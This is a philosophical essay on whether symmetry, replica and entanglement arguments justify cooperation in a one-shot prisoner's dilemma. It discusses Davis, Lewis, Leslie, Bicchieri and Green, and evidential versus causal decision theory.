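# Bicchieri and Green on whether symmetry arguments justify cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma

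## The prisoner's dilemma and Davis's argument from shared rationality

In "Symmetry Arguments for Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma," the philosophers Cristina Bicchieri and Mitchell Green ask whether someone who is sure that another person will choose exactly as she does therefore has a good reason to cooperate. Kluwer published the essay in 1997 in the second volume of *Contemporary Action Theory*, edited by Ghita Holmström-Hintikka and Raimo Tuomela, and Oxford University Press reprinted it in 1999 in *The Logic of Strategy*.

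The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Most game theorists hold that defecting is the rational choice when the game is played once. A symmetry argument is an attempt to show that cooperating is rational because the two players are in the same position. Later writers keep returning to the version by the philosopher Lawrence Davis.

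### The game and the case for defecting

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in early 1950 had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners, in which a prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each a lighter sentence for confessing. A prisoner who stays silent cooperates with the other prisoner, and one who confesses defects.

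*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Howard 1988) gives the game the payoffs below. The first number in each pair is Row's payoff and the second is Column's, and higher is better.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row is one unit better off defecting in either case, so she can choose to defect without knowing what Column will do. This is an application of the principle of dominance, which is to choose an option that gives a better result than the alternative whatever the other player does. Column is in the same position, so two players who follow the principle get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each if both had cooperated.

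Howard lists two other arguments for defecting, though he thinks the dominance argument is the most powerful. The first is that mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices where neither player could gain by changing her own choice alone. The second is that defection guarantees a payoff of at least 1, while cooperation could yield 0.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a player needs to know only her own payoffs to use the dominance argument. She does not need to know whether the other player is rational.

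The argument does need the two choices to be independent. This usually means that neither player's choice has any causal effect on the other's. In *The "Inescapable" Prisoner's Dilemma*, Haji (1989), following his teacher Fred Feldman, instead requires that each player would make the same choice no matter what the other chose. This condition is stricter, because someone could accept that Row has no effect on Column and still think that if Row were to defect, Column would turn out to have defected too. Haji's condition excludes this by definition, so anyone who adopts it has already ruled out the symmetry argument.

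### Davis's argument

Davis published "Prisoners, Paradox, and Rationality" in 1977 and returned to the subject in 1985 with "Is the Symmetry Argument Valid?". His aim, according to Reiner (1995), in *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, was to show that under certain conditions cooperation is what reason prescribes in a single play of the game. Laid out in steps, the reasoning is as follows:

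1. Both players are rational, and each knows this of the other.
2. They face the same payoffs with the same information, and reason prescribes one choice to anyone in that position.
3. Rational players do what reason prescribes, so both will choose alike. Only mutual cooperation and mutual defection can occur.
4. Each player prefers mutual cooperation, worth 2 to her, to mutual defection, worth 1.
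5. So each should cooperate.

Howard compares the players to two good students who work the same sum and are bound to get the same answer. He calls this "clearly an unusual argument!" and credits it first to Anatol Rapoport, who included it in *Two-Person Game Theory* in 1966. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) calls Rapoport's passage possibly the earliest statement that cooperating in this game is rational. Howard adds that Rapoport did not press the point hard and later supported a different resolution. Douglas Hofstadter reached the same conclusion independently in a 1983 *Scientific American* column. *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality On Symmetric Games* (2017) quotes his claim that ideal reasoners in the same situation "will necessarily come up with the identical answer eventually".

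### One prescription, but which?

The premise that reason prescribes a single choice needs some care if the players may randomise, each cooperating with some probability *p*. Players who reason alike will settle on the same *p*, but their actual moves can still differ, so the two matching outcomes are no longer the only possible ones. With Howard's payoffs, certain cooperation is still best, because each player's expected payoff is 2*p*² + 3*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)², which simplifies to 1 + *p* and is greatest when *p* = 1. But if the temptation payoff is raised from 3 to 5, the expected payoff becomes 1 + 3*p* − 2*p*². This peaks at 2.125 when *p* = 3/4, slightly more than the 2 from certain cooperation.

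*Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* reports the same pattern, with full cooperation when the temptation to defect is low and a probabilistic strategy when it is high. The change occurs where the payoff for mutual cooperation equals the average of the payoffs for lone defection and lone cooperation. So even if the argument is sound, it supports full cooperation in only some prisoner's dilemmas.

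Even if we ignore randomising and grant that reason prescribes one definite move to both players, matching alone cannot exclude mutual defection, because two defectors match each other just as well as two cooperators do. Dominance is an independent argument that reason prescribes defection. If that argument is right, it is still true that both players will do what reason prescribes, and they both defect. This is awkward for Davis, because the clearest ground for thinking that reason prescribes a single move in this game is that one option dominates the other.

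Dekel and Gul argue in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* that the symmetry argument rests on confusing a conclusion with an assumption. That the players act alike is a conclusion about how rational players behave, and someone who considers behaving otherwise "cannot expect that assumptions made about his own behavior will continue to hold". Suppose a theory predicts that both players defect, and Row considers whether she would do better by cooperating. According to the symmetry argument, Column would cooperate too, and Row would get 2. But in the theory Column defects because Column is rational, and Row's lapse would not change that, so Row would get 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia also refers readers to Ken Binmore, who reformulated the argument in 1994 and rebutted it at length.

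A defender of Davis can reply that Row is not contemplating a lapse. She hasn't yet worked out what reason prescribes, and she is comparing two hypotheses. If it prescribes cooperation, both players will cooperate and she gets 2; if it prescribes defection, both will defect and she gets 1. This is a fair description of someone in the middle of deliberating, but it doesn't show that reason prescribes cooperation, because the first hypothesis being better for Row is no evidence that it is true. Howard's two students will agree on the answer to their sum, but neither would work it out by asking which answer they would both like best. To get from "it would be better for us if reason prescribed cooperation" to "reason prescribes cooperation", Davis needs a further principle about how reason works, and any principle that justified this step would compete with dominance.

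Inferring "if I defect, she will defect" from "the mismatched outcomes will not occur" is also a logical trap. Dekel and Gul retell a puzzle by the economist Giacomo Bonanno that shows the problem. An agent can have 100 dollars or nothing. Being rational, he will not take nothing. In elementary logic a conditional with a false "if" clause counts as true, so it is true that if he takes nothing, he gets at least 1,000 dollars. Since 1,000 is more than 100, under a rule of rationality that uses such conditionals, he should not take the 100 dollars either, which leaves him with no rational option. Similarly, Row's certainty that she and Column will not differ makes "if I defect, she will defect" true in the elementary sense, but to make a decision she needs to know what would happen if she defected.

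### The temptation to switch

A different objection supposes that the argument has convinced Row, and that she believes it has convinced Column too. She then expects Column to cooperate, which gives her a reason to defect, since she would get 3 by defecting and only 2 by cooperating. This is Collins's main complaint in *The Prisoner's Dilemma Paradox* (2022). He argues that a decision to stay silent would be rational only if it were stable when the prisoner compared it with her alternatives, and that it is not stable, because a prisoner who has persuaded herself to stay silent can save herself a year in jail by confessing.

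A defender of the argument can reply to this. In Howard's statement of it, Column will do whatever Row *eventually* decides to do, and Row's second thoughts are part of reaching that decision. If Row's reasoning takes her from cooperation to defection, then Column, who reasons as she does, will also switch, and both will get 1. Row can foresee this, so 3 was never available to her. Davis also held a general view that supports this reply. Maitzen and Wilson (2003) report in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress* that he took the rational choice for an agent to depend on what that agent knows. Row knows that the two choices will match, so, on this reply, she ought to compare 2 with 1 and ignore the other two cells of the table.

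Collins and Davis's defender disagree about what Row may hold fixed when she imagines switching. She gains a unit by switching if Column's choice is held fixed, as Collins assumes, but loses one if the two players' choices must still match, as Davis's defender assumes.

Bonanno's *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma* helps locate this disagreement fairly precisely. He uses a minimal definition of rationality, on which a choice is rational if it is optimal given the chooser's preferences and beliefs. Suppose Row believes that Column will cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects. She then expects 2 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so cooperating is rational by this definition, and dominance reasoning cannot show otherwise. A critic has to challenge the beliefs themselves, and cannot do so on grounds of logical incoherence because, as Bonanno observes, they are consistent.

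Critics appeal to causal independence. Bonanno cites William Harper, who treats it as part of the idealisation behind a payoff table, and Robert Stalnaker, who holds that one player's choice cannot influence what the others believe or do. Bonanno turns their view into a restriction on beliefs. When Row supposes that she acts differently, she must still consider possible exactly the same moves by Column. If she expects Column to cooperate, she must then expect a payoff of 3 from defecting. The objection from switching therefore succeeds under this restriction, but the defender's reply stands without it.

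The dispute depends on whether causal independence justifies the restriction. Collins thinks it obviously does. The choices of his two prisoners, Andrea and Bryan, are causally independent, so nothing about Andrea's silence necessitates Bryan's. But a symmetry argument need not claim that Row influences Column, any more than that one student's answer influences the other's. The defender claims that Row can infer something about Column's choice from her own, and he thinks this is enough. Howard mentions A. J. Ayer's parallel of the Calvinist who abstains from sin in order to *have been* saved. Most people will feel that the Calvinist is making a mistake. His virtue may be a sign of salvation, but he treats it as a means to salvation, which was settled before he was born. It is harder to say whether Row makes the same mistake.

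The argument can also be made without certainty. Collins discusses a version, taken from Mark Sainsbury, in which a prisoner thinks it only likely that the choices will match. If both prisoners confess, each gets five years, and if both stay silent, each gets one. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets ten years. Staying silent then gives a shorter expected sentence when the probability of a match is above about 71 per cent. With Howard's payoffs, the threshold is 75 per cent. Collins rejects both this calculation and the original argument because they make one prisoner's decision conditional on the other's.

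### What the players must know about each other

The dominance argument requires a player to know only their own payoffs. Davis's argument requires much more, and common knowledge is the theme of Reiner's article on it. Common knowledge of rationality means that both players are rational, each knows that the other is, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

Combining the argument with Davis's principle about information shows why such a long chain is necessary. Row expects a match because reason prescribes the same thing to both players. What reason prescribes to Column depends on Column's information, so that information must be like Row's. Row knows that Column is rational, so Column must know that Row is. Row must also know that Column knows this, or she could not infer the match, and Column must likewise know that Row knows Column is rational. Each link requires another,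 and if the chain stops somewhere, one player may know something the other does not, and the claim that they are in the same position is no longer secure.

Game theorists start from the same assumption as Davis and reach the opposite conclusion. Dekel and Gul report the standard result that when rationality is common knowledge, players choose only strategies that survive the repeated deletion of dominated ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, a single round of deletion removes cooperation. This result can't settle the dispute by itself, because its definition of rationality already assumes that each player weighs her options against a fixed view of what the other will do. But it does show that common knowledge of rationality isn't enough by itself to produce cooperation.

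Maitzen and Wilson think that the set-up fails at this point. They say that a rational player cooperates only if she believes that the other will, and that each player's payoff depends on whether the other cooperates. Row's payoff therefore depends on whether Column believes that Row believes that Column believes, and so on forever, and nobody can understand a proposition of infinite length. This argument seems too quick, because Bonanno represents beliefs about beliefs with a small set of possible states and a rule specifying which states each player considers possible in each state, so he never has to write out the infinite proposition.

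Howard avoids the regress differently, by replacing players who know each other to be rational with computer programs that can read each other's code. One of them, MIRROR, cooperates when its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Howard imagines a tournament of five MIRROR programs and five that always defect, in which each program plays every other once. The defectors earn 9 points each, 1 from each of nine games. Each MIRROR earns 13 points, 2 from each of the four other MIRRORs and 1 from each of the five defectors. Switching to defection at the last minute would not help a MIRROR program, because the altered program would no longer be a copy of MIRROR, and MIRROR would defect against it.

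Howard concludes that Rapoport's strange argument becomes "completely clear" in this model. But each program's text is an input to the other's decision, so changing one program changes what the other does. The prisoners sit in separate cells, and neither can inspect the other's reasoning. Howard shows that being a certain kind of player is beneficial when opponents can recognise it, but Davis needed to show that choosing cooperation is beneficial when they can't.

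Shared rationality is a reason to expect both players to choose alike only as long as both do what reason prescribes. It is therefore no reason to expect a match when Row asks what would happen if she chose the option reason doesn't prescribe. An accomplice who was an exact replica of Row, by contrast, would match her mistakes as well.

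## Lewis's replicas and the two ways of weighing a choice

A replica is a player so similar to oneself that its choice is a good or perfect guide to one's own. The philosopher David Lewis brought replicas into the debate in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979). He notes there that Davis considers partners who are alike because both are rational, and adds that partners can also be alike because they are irrational in the same ways.

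The replica argument therefore assumes less than Davis's. Row only has to believe that her choice and Column's are correlated, so that her cooperating is evidence that Column cooperates and her defecting is evidence that Column defects. The correlation need not be perfect, and Row does not have to assume that reason prescribes a single choice or that she and Column have common knowledge of each other's rationality.

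### From the predictor to the other prisoner

Lewis starts from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player faces two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if he predicted she would take only that box, or left it empty if he predicted she would take both.

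She gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whatever the predictor has done, so that choice is dominant. Yet people who take only the opaque box usually leave with $1,000,000, compared with $1,000 for those who take both.

Several authors had noticed that this resembles the prisoner's dilemma, but Lewis argues that the two are the same problem. He first retells the dilemma with Newcomb's sums of money. Each prisoner may take $1,000, which counts as defecting. If she leaves it, she gets no reward for doing so, but the other prisoner receives $1,000,000. Two cooperators get a million each and two defectors a thousand each, while a lone defector gets $1,001,000 and her partner nothing. Each prisoner's situation then comes down to three facts:

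1. She can take a thousand dollars or leave it.
2. She may also get a million, but nothing she does now has any effect on whether she gets it.
3. She gets the million if and only if the other prisoner leaves his thousand.

The first two facts are also true of the player in Newcomb's problem. The third differs, because she gets her million if and only if the predictor has predicted that she will leave her thousand. Lewis eliminates this difference by removing the inessential parts of the story one at a time.

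First, the prediction doesn't have to come before the player's choice. Making it early is a convenient way to ensure that she cannot influence it, but it could be made at the same time or later if she still had no effect on it. Second, nobody has to make a prediction at all. It is enough for the money to depend on the outcome of some process, provided that this outcome *could* warrant a prediction. A computer could run the process and send a pulse of current to a machine that supplies the million.

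Lewis thinks the best process of this kind is simulation, which means making a replica of the player, putting it in a replica of her predicament, and seeing whether it takes its thousand. The replica might be an atom-for-atom duplicate, a pattern of bits in a computer or even beads on an abacus. But the easiest replica to find is another person in the same predicament, such as the other prisoner. The player then gets her million if and only if the other prisoner leaves his thousand, which is the third fact about the prisoner's dilemma. The same reasoning applies to her partner, so the game consists of two Newcomb problems side by side.

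Lewis admits that an ordinary fellow prisoner is a poor replica. This raises the question of how good a replica must be before the two ways of weighing a choice recommend different actions.

### Evidence and effects

The answer depends on which of two theories of rational choice one accepts. Evidential decision theory weighs outcomes by their probability given that one performs the act, while causal decision theory weighs them by what the act would bring about. The two theories usually agree. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student who studies for an exam raises her chance of passing and also gains evidence that she will pass, so both theories favour studying if passing matters enough to her.

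They can disagree about replicas. Let *p* be the probability that Column's choice matches Row's, whichever choice Row makes. With the payoffs 3, 2, 1 and 0, the evidential values are:

- cooperating: 2*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 2*p*
- defecting: 1*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 2*p*

Cooperating has the higher value when 2*p* > 3 − 2*p*, that is, when *p* > 0.75, the threshold already given for Howard's payoffs. With Lewis's payoffs, cooperating is worth 1,000,000*p* dollars and defecting 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*p*, so the threshold is only 0.5005, and a replica barely more reliable than a coin toss is enough to give cooperating the higher value.

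Lewis gives a general formula for the threshold, (1 + *r*)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. In the smaller game, defecting always adds 1 to Row's payoff and Column's cooperation always adds 2, so *r* is 1/2 and the threshold is 0.75. The evidential case for cooperating is strong when a player gains little by defecting and a lot from the other's cooperation. Below the threshold, both theories recommend defecting.

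For the causal calculation, let *q* be the probability that Column cooperates. Row cannot influence Column, so the same *q* applies to both of her options:

- cooperating: 2*q* + 0(1 − *q*) = 2*q*
- defecting: 3*q* + 1(1 − *q*) = 1 + 2*q*

Defecting is worth one unit more than cooperating, whatever *q* is. Row may well revise *q* upwards as she notices herself leaning towards cooperation, but this raises the value of both choices equally. The probability of a match doesn't appear in the calculation, as the last column of this table shows.

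| Probability of a match | Evidential value of cooperating | Evidential value of defecting | Causal advantage of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom row is not clearly an exception, even though a player who is certain of a match seems to be choosing simply between 2 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the parallel exception for a perfect predictor in Newcomb's problem, because someone who takes only the opaque box is certain to get a million but would still have done better by taking both.

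The definition of *p* requires a match to be likely *whichever* choice Row makes. Jordan Howard Sobel, another causal decision theorist, pointed out in 1985 that a player can be nearly certain of a match without meeting this condition. Suppose Row is 99 per cent sure that she will cooperate and, on separate grounds, 99 per cent sure that Column will. She is then about 98 per cent sure that they will match. But if she defected, she would have no reason to change her mind about Column, so the evidential value of defecting is 2.98, against 1.98 for cooperating. Even on the evidential theory, then, being sure of a match gives Row a reason to cooperate only if she would also expect a match after defecting.

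### Lewis's own verdict

Lewis favours defecting "no matter how much alike the two partners may be", though the replica argument may at first suggest that he defends cooperation. He reasons causally. The other prisoner will either defect or not, regardless of what Lewis does, and in both cases Lewis is a thousand dollars better off if he defects. In *Causal decision theory* (1981, reprinted 1988), he objects that the noncausal theory recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news", which means choosing an act because it would be a welcome sign of something one cannot control.

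Lewis uses replicas to answer people who refuse to draw lessons from Newcomb's problem because they find it too bizarre. If every prisoner's dilemma between sufficiently similar people is a Newcomb problem, he says, then such conflicts are "deplorably common in real life". Experimenters have had real twins play the game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the prisoner's dilemma, twins are more likely to cooperate than strangers, though there seems to be no suggestion that the replica argument is the reason.

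Critics of the causal theory usually complain that its followers do worse. Pairs of replicas who cooperate get 2 each, and pairs who defect get 1 each. Causal theorists reply that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. They can agree that, before the predictor examines you, it would be wise to cultivate a disposition to take one box, and still hold that taking one box is a mistake once the prediction has been made. This position seems consistent to me, though it means accepting that a rational person may have good reason to make herself act irrationally later.

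The evidential theory may not always favour cooperation between twins either. *Impartiality and causal decision theory* discusses an argument by the philosopher Ellery Eells about twins who tend to choose alike because they have the same beliefs and desires. Row knows her own beliefs and desires before she acts, so she can already infer whatever they indicate about Column, and her act gives her no further evidence. With no correlation left, the evidential theory also recommends defecting. The argument works well for twins who merely start from the same motives, but it is less convincing for an exact replica, who would match Row's deliberation at every step, including any slip between her motives and her choice. Until Row knows how her deliberation will end, her choice still gives her new evidence about such a replica.

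### Does certainty remove the dilemma?

José Luis Bermúdez objected in 2013 to Lewis's claim that the two problems are the same. For Column's choice to serve as a prediction of Row's, Bermúdez argues, the players must be highly confident that they are similar enough to simulate each other. But then they cannot take seriously the two outcomes in which their choices differ. A prisoner's dilemma requires players to take all four outcomes seriously, so he concludes that these players are not in one.

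Céspedes (2013) argued in *There are replicas and replicas* that the objection is unsound and Lewis was right. Mark Walker replied that Bermúdez was presupposing that the prisoner's dilemma is harder to resolve than Newcomb's problem. Bermúdez responded in 2015 by distinguishing strategic choice, where each player must consider what the others will rationally do, from parametric choice, where a single agent chooses against a fixed background. He classed the prisoner's dilemma as strategic and Newcomb's problem as parametric, since the predictor has no stake in the outcome and merely responds to what he expects the player to do. Walker answered that this distinction can't support rejecting Lewis's view.

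The original objection is weaker against Lewis's own text, because he never requires high confidence in a match. At a reliability of 0.51, all four outcomes are possible and the two theories already disagree about his game. The objection applies only to near-perfect replicas, but Bicchieri and Green have such players in mind when they ask about someone who is *sure* of a match.

Even there, it seems to exclude too much. On the standard analysis, players with common knowledge of rationality both defect, and a player who works this out can be sure that three of the four outcomes will not occur. Nobody concludes that such players have stopped playing a prisoner's dilemma. The table lists what a player would get from each pair of choices, and it can be correct even about pairs she is certain will never occur. Bermúdez could respond that rational players rule outcomes out by reasoning about the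 game, whereas replicas rule them out before they start reasoning. That difference is real, but it affects what a player may assume while deliberating, not the payoffs.

### Leslie's double

The philosopher John Leslie, in *Ensuring Two Bird Deaths With One Throw* (1991), thinks Lewis saw how strong the replica case was and then refused to accept it. Leslie imagines crossing a plain and reaching what looks like an enormous mirror. He pushes a hand against it and feels flesh. He has met his double in a symmetric, fully deterministic universe, and the double does everything he does at the same moment. If Leslie throws a stone and kills a bird, his double's stone kills another.

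Leslie concedes that he does not cause the second death, since the double throws the second stone. But he claims that he can *ensure* it, because if he threw a stone, the double would too. He calls this relation "quasi-causation" and maintains that it is as good as causation for getting things done, so that someone who wants a bird killed on the far side only has to kill one on the near side.

He then imagines a prisoner's dilemma in which he sits opposite a computer replica of himself, with one button for confessing and one for not confessing. He gains a thousand minutes of freedom if both confess and a million if neither does. The replica has copied him perfectly, even when he bit his tongue while waving his arms anticlockwise. Would anyone in this position really confess on the grounds that their choice does not cause the replica's?

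Leslie objects that the dominance argument treats the two choices as if they had no connection. To illustrate the problem, he replaces the computer with an actor who watches him and tries to copy him, occasionally failing. Dominance reasoning from the same table of four outcomes would still seem to favor confessing, but confessing would be foolish because Leslie's choice now causes the actor's. A causal theorist can agree with this, because dominance reasoning does fail when one choice influences the other. The disagreement is about choices that are correlated but don't influence each other, so the actor example doesn't address it.

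Like Lewis, Leslie extends his conclusion to imperfect replicas. He would decline to confess even if the replica failed to match him 49 per cent of the time, since a million minutes is far more than a thousand. If confessing alone added only one minute to the million, any reliability above 0.5000005 would be enough. He also applies the idea to elections. A Democrat who votes may thereby ensure that hundreds of similar Democrats do the same, though he admits that she may also bring out some Republicans.

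Leslie's most important claim is the conditional "if I threw a stone, he would too". Some versions of causal decision theory use the probabilities of such conditionals. If Row were entitled to say both "if I cooperated, Column would" and "if I defected, Column would", then even on those versions she should compare 2 with 1 and cooperate. Causal theorists reject the pair because they hold fixed everything Row cannot influence, including what Column will do. Leslie instead holds fixed the symmetry between the players and lets the double's behaviour vary with his own.

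Leslie does limit this claim. He considers a gene that both inclines people to smoke and gives them a disease, and denies that a smoker ensures that her identical twin has the gene or the disease. In his view, a person can quasi-cause behaviour that arises from shared factors but not the shared factors themselves. So he need not conclude that people should avoid smoking merely because it would be bad news about their genes. But in a deterministic universe the double's throw follows from his earlier state and the laws of nature. Had the double acted differently, either that state or those laws would have been different. It is hard to see how Leslie can ensure the throw without also ensuring the earlier state or the laws.

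## What Bicchieri and Green conclude about matching choices

Whether Leslie's double would throw a stone if Leslie did depends on what stays fixed when Leslie imagines throwing. Bicchieri and Green distinguish between a player being certain that the choices will match and the laws of nature making a mismatch impossible. Bonanno, whose chapter summarises their essay, says that they wanted to clarify what follows from assuming that the two players' choices will be the same, which is called the identicality assumption.

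Bonanno mentions two grounds on which people have defended this assumption: the symmetry of the game, which Davis relied on, and special circumstances, such as the players being identical twins. Either might make Row certain that the choices will match, but we can't tell from either whether a mismatch is impossible or just won't happen.

### A model with beliefs and laws

A payoff table lists the players' options and how they rank the outcomes, but not what they believe. Game theorists add beliefs by modeling the game with a set of states, in each of which every player makes a particular choice. For each player, a relation links any state to the states she considers possible there. She believes whatever is true in all the linked states, and she can be wrong because the actual state need not be one of them.

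If only choices matter, the prisoner's dilemma needs four states: CC, CD, DC and DD, with Row's choice first. Bonanno reports that Bicchieri and Green (p. 180 of the 1999 printing) add a relation of "nomic accessibility". This relation links one state to another if everything that occurs in the second is consistent with the laws of nature that hold in the first.

The model can then represent both doxastic possibility, which is what a player's beliefs leave open, and nomic possibility, which is what the laws of nature leave open. Bonanno also calls nomic possibility causal possibility. He illustrates the difference with Ann, who wants hot water and doesn't know that the labels on her two taps are swapped. Her beliefs rule out getting hot water from the tap marked "cold", but hot water would come out if she turned it on.

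### When only beliefs rule out a mismatch

Suppose that Row, before choosing, believes that only CC and DD can occur, although the laws allow all four outcomes. She might believe this because Column has matched her in every earlier game. The table shows what would have happened if she had chosen differently, depending on what she holds fixed.

| Actual outcome | Row switches, Column's choice fixed | Row switches, match fixed |
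|---|---|---|
| CC (Row gets 2) | DC (Row gets 3) | DD (Row gets 1) |
| DD (Row gets 1) | CD (Row gets 0) | CC (Row gets 2) |

A causal reasoner uses the middle column, because she cannot influence Column's choice. She would gain a unit by defecting if the outcome is going to be CC, and lose a unit by cooperating if it is going to be DD. So she defects, even though she is certain that DC will not occur. There is nothing odd about considering an outcome that one is certain will not occur. A driver can be certain that she won't swerve into oncoming traffic partly because she knows what would happen if she did.

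But nomic accessibility alone doesn't give this result. Row defects in both DC and DD, and both are accessible from CC. The laws allow DC, but this doesn't show that DC *would* happen if she defected. In another of Bonanno's examples, the second player is a computer that receives Row's choice as input and copies it. The laws of nature also allow a mismatch here, since someone could have programmed the computer differently, but if Row defected, so would the computer.

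The causal reasoner therefore also needs a rule for deciding which state would have been actual if Row had chosen differently. Bonanno uses the theory of conditionals developed by Stalnaker and Lewis. In this theory, "if Row defected, Column would cooperate" is true if, among the states where Row defects, Column cooperates in those most similar to the actual state. The theory does not specify which similarities count. The causal reasoner includes similarity in Column's choice because Row has no effect on it.

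### When the laws rule out a mismatch

Now suppose that the laws themselves exclude CD and DC, and that both players have cooperated. If we hold the laws fixed, Column would have defected if Row had, and Row would have got 1, so she was right to cooperate. If we instead hold Column's choice fixed, Row would have got 3 by defecting, but only in a state that breaks a law.

Suppose Row thinks CC and DD equally likely. The philosopher Fusco states that if a causal theorist is certain that some fact is causally independent of her options, supposing that she takes one of them should not change that fact's probability. Under this constraint, Column's cooperation keeps a probability of one half whatever Row does, so defecting is worth 2 on average and cooperating 1. If Row instead holds the law fixed, cooperating is worth 2 and defecting 1.

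Both calculations have a problem. If Row keeps Column's probabilities fixed and supposes that she herself defects, she gives a 50 per cent chance to an outcome that she knows the laws forbid. If she keeps the laws fixed instead, she lets Column's choice vary with hers although she has no influence on it. Fusco discusses a related challenge from the philosopher Adam Elga, who argues that no way of supposing an act lets the causal theorist both bet sensibly on whether a set of laws is true and take both boxes in a Newcomb problem whose payoffs depend on the same laws.

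In *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, Kment proposes judging an option by the possible worlds where the agent takes it and every fact that her decision does not causally affect stays as it actually is. This natural rule is hard to apply here. If both players have in fact cooperated, Column's cooperation is one of the unaffected facts, and presumably the law is another. But the two cannot both hold in a world where Row defects.

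Row could avoid the problem if the law made her choice influence Column's. Dominance reasoning would then fail for the ordinary reason that the choices are not independent. The puzzle remains only if a law can make the choices match without either affecting the other.

### The analogy with entangled particles

Bonanno reports that Bicchieri and Green suggest this combination is possible, because one could construct a version of the Einstein-Podolsky-Rosen (EPR) phenomenon with agents in place of particles (p. 184). In the EPR phenomenon, measurements on two "entangled" particles give correlated results even when the particles are far apart.

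In *Do the EPR Correlations Pose a Problem for Causal Decision Theory?*, Koberinski, Dunlap and Harper describe a typical set-up with two devices, each of which has three settings and answers "yes" or "no". The devices always give the same answer when they are on the same setting, and agree 25 per cent of the time when their settings differ. Each device on its own answers at random, with "yes" and "no" equally likely.

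The physicist John Bell proved in 1964 that no local causal connection can account for correlations like these. For example, the particles in each pair cannot be leaving their source with a shared list of answers, such as "yes, yes, no". With three settings and only two possible answers, at least two of the settings must have the same answer. If the experimenters picked two different settings at random, the devices would therefore agree at least a third of the time, unless the lists were somehow correlated with the settings they picked. The devices actually agree a quarter of the time.

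If Row's and Column's choices matched in the way the answers do, the players would be like two devices on the same setting, always doing the same thing although neither affects the other and no shared instructions determine what they do. If particles really behave this way, a lawful match between causally independent events is not a contradiction. Whether they do depends on how one interprets quantum mechanics. On the de Broglie–Bohm interpretation, for instance, what an experimenter decides to measure on one particle influences the other.

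Bicchieri and Green conclude, in Bonanno's words, that "there may indeed be a coherent nomic interpretation of the identicality assumption", though it may be controversial. Even if the assumption is coherent, it does not follow that Row should cooperate or that any actual pair of players satisfies it. Bonanno's own conclusion is less cautious. He says that the scenario lets a player coherently believe that the choices are both correlated and causally independent.

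One reason for controversy is that people control their choices, whereas experimenters control only their devices' settings, not the answers the devices give. If Row could pick her "answer" at will and Column always matched it, she could send a message to anyone watching Column by cooperating for "yes" and defecting for "no". Koberinski and colleagues reject a controllable causal connection between the two sides because it would allow such signalling. So if Row's move is as random as a device's answer, it is hard to see it as her choice, but if she controls it, Column's move looks very much like an effect of hers.

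Leslie and his double match because their universe is symmetric as well as deterministic. When Leslie sees a snake creeping up on his double, he is afraid of a different snake, the one that must be creeping up on him. Each runs because of his own fear. Leslie can't send a message through his double either, because anyone watching the double has a counterpart watching Leslie and learns nothing that the counterpart doesn't. But the same laws with a less symmetric past would allow a mismatch, so the double isn't a better example. In Bicchieri and Green's model, he belongs with the players whose beliefs alone rule out a mismatch.

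### Whether causal reasoners can count a lawful match

Game theorists, including Harper and Stalnaker, usually assume causal independence. Choices that match without either influencing the other are consistent with that assumption. They violate only the stronger restriction that Bonanno derives from it, that Row must expect the same moves from Column whichever option she supposes herself to take.

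Harper also co-wrote the paper on EPR correlations, in which he and his colleagues argue that causal decision theory, despite its name, is about physical dependencies in general. Causes are the most familiar kind, but quantum mechanics also includes lawlike correlations that may not be causal. On this view, a causal theorist should set her confidence in "if I did A, S would happen" equal to what she takes to be the chance of S given A. If a law guarantees that Column matches Row, the chance that he cooperates given that she does is 1. Row then compares a payoff of 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates.

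Koberinski and colleagues do not draw this conclusion about the prisoner's dilemma, and their account does not treat every correlation as relevant to the choice. In their small Newcomb problem, one box visibly contains $50 and the other contains $1,000 if a personality test taken two days ago indicated that the player would take only that box. If the test is right 60 per cent of the time, taking one box has an evidential value of $600 and taking both has one of $450. They still present the causal case for taking both, which is that giving up the $50 can't improve the player's chance of getting the $1,000. An accomplice who merely resembles Row is like the personality test, and only a match guaranteed by a law of nature would be like the entangled particles.

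Arif Ahmed and Adam Caulton take a different view of what causal decision theory permits. In *Causal Decision Theory and EPR correlations* (2014), they argue that on three of eight hypotheses about the EPR experiment, the theory conflicts with the observed statistics. They consider a bet that costs *z* and pays 1 if two devices on the same setting agree. Since the devices always agree, the bet is worth taking at any price below 1. But if the causal theorist must treat causally independent results as statistically independent, she can't rule out disagreement and will turn down some of these bets.

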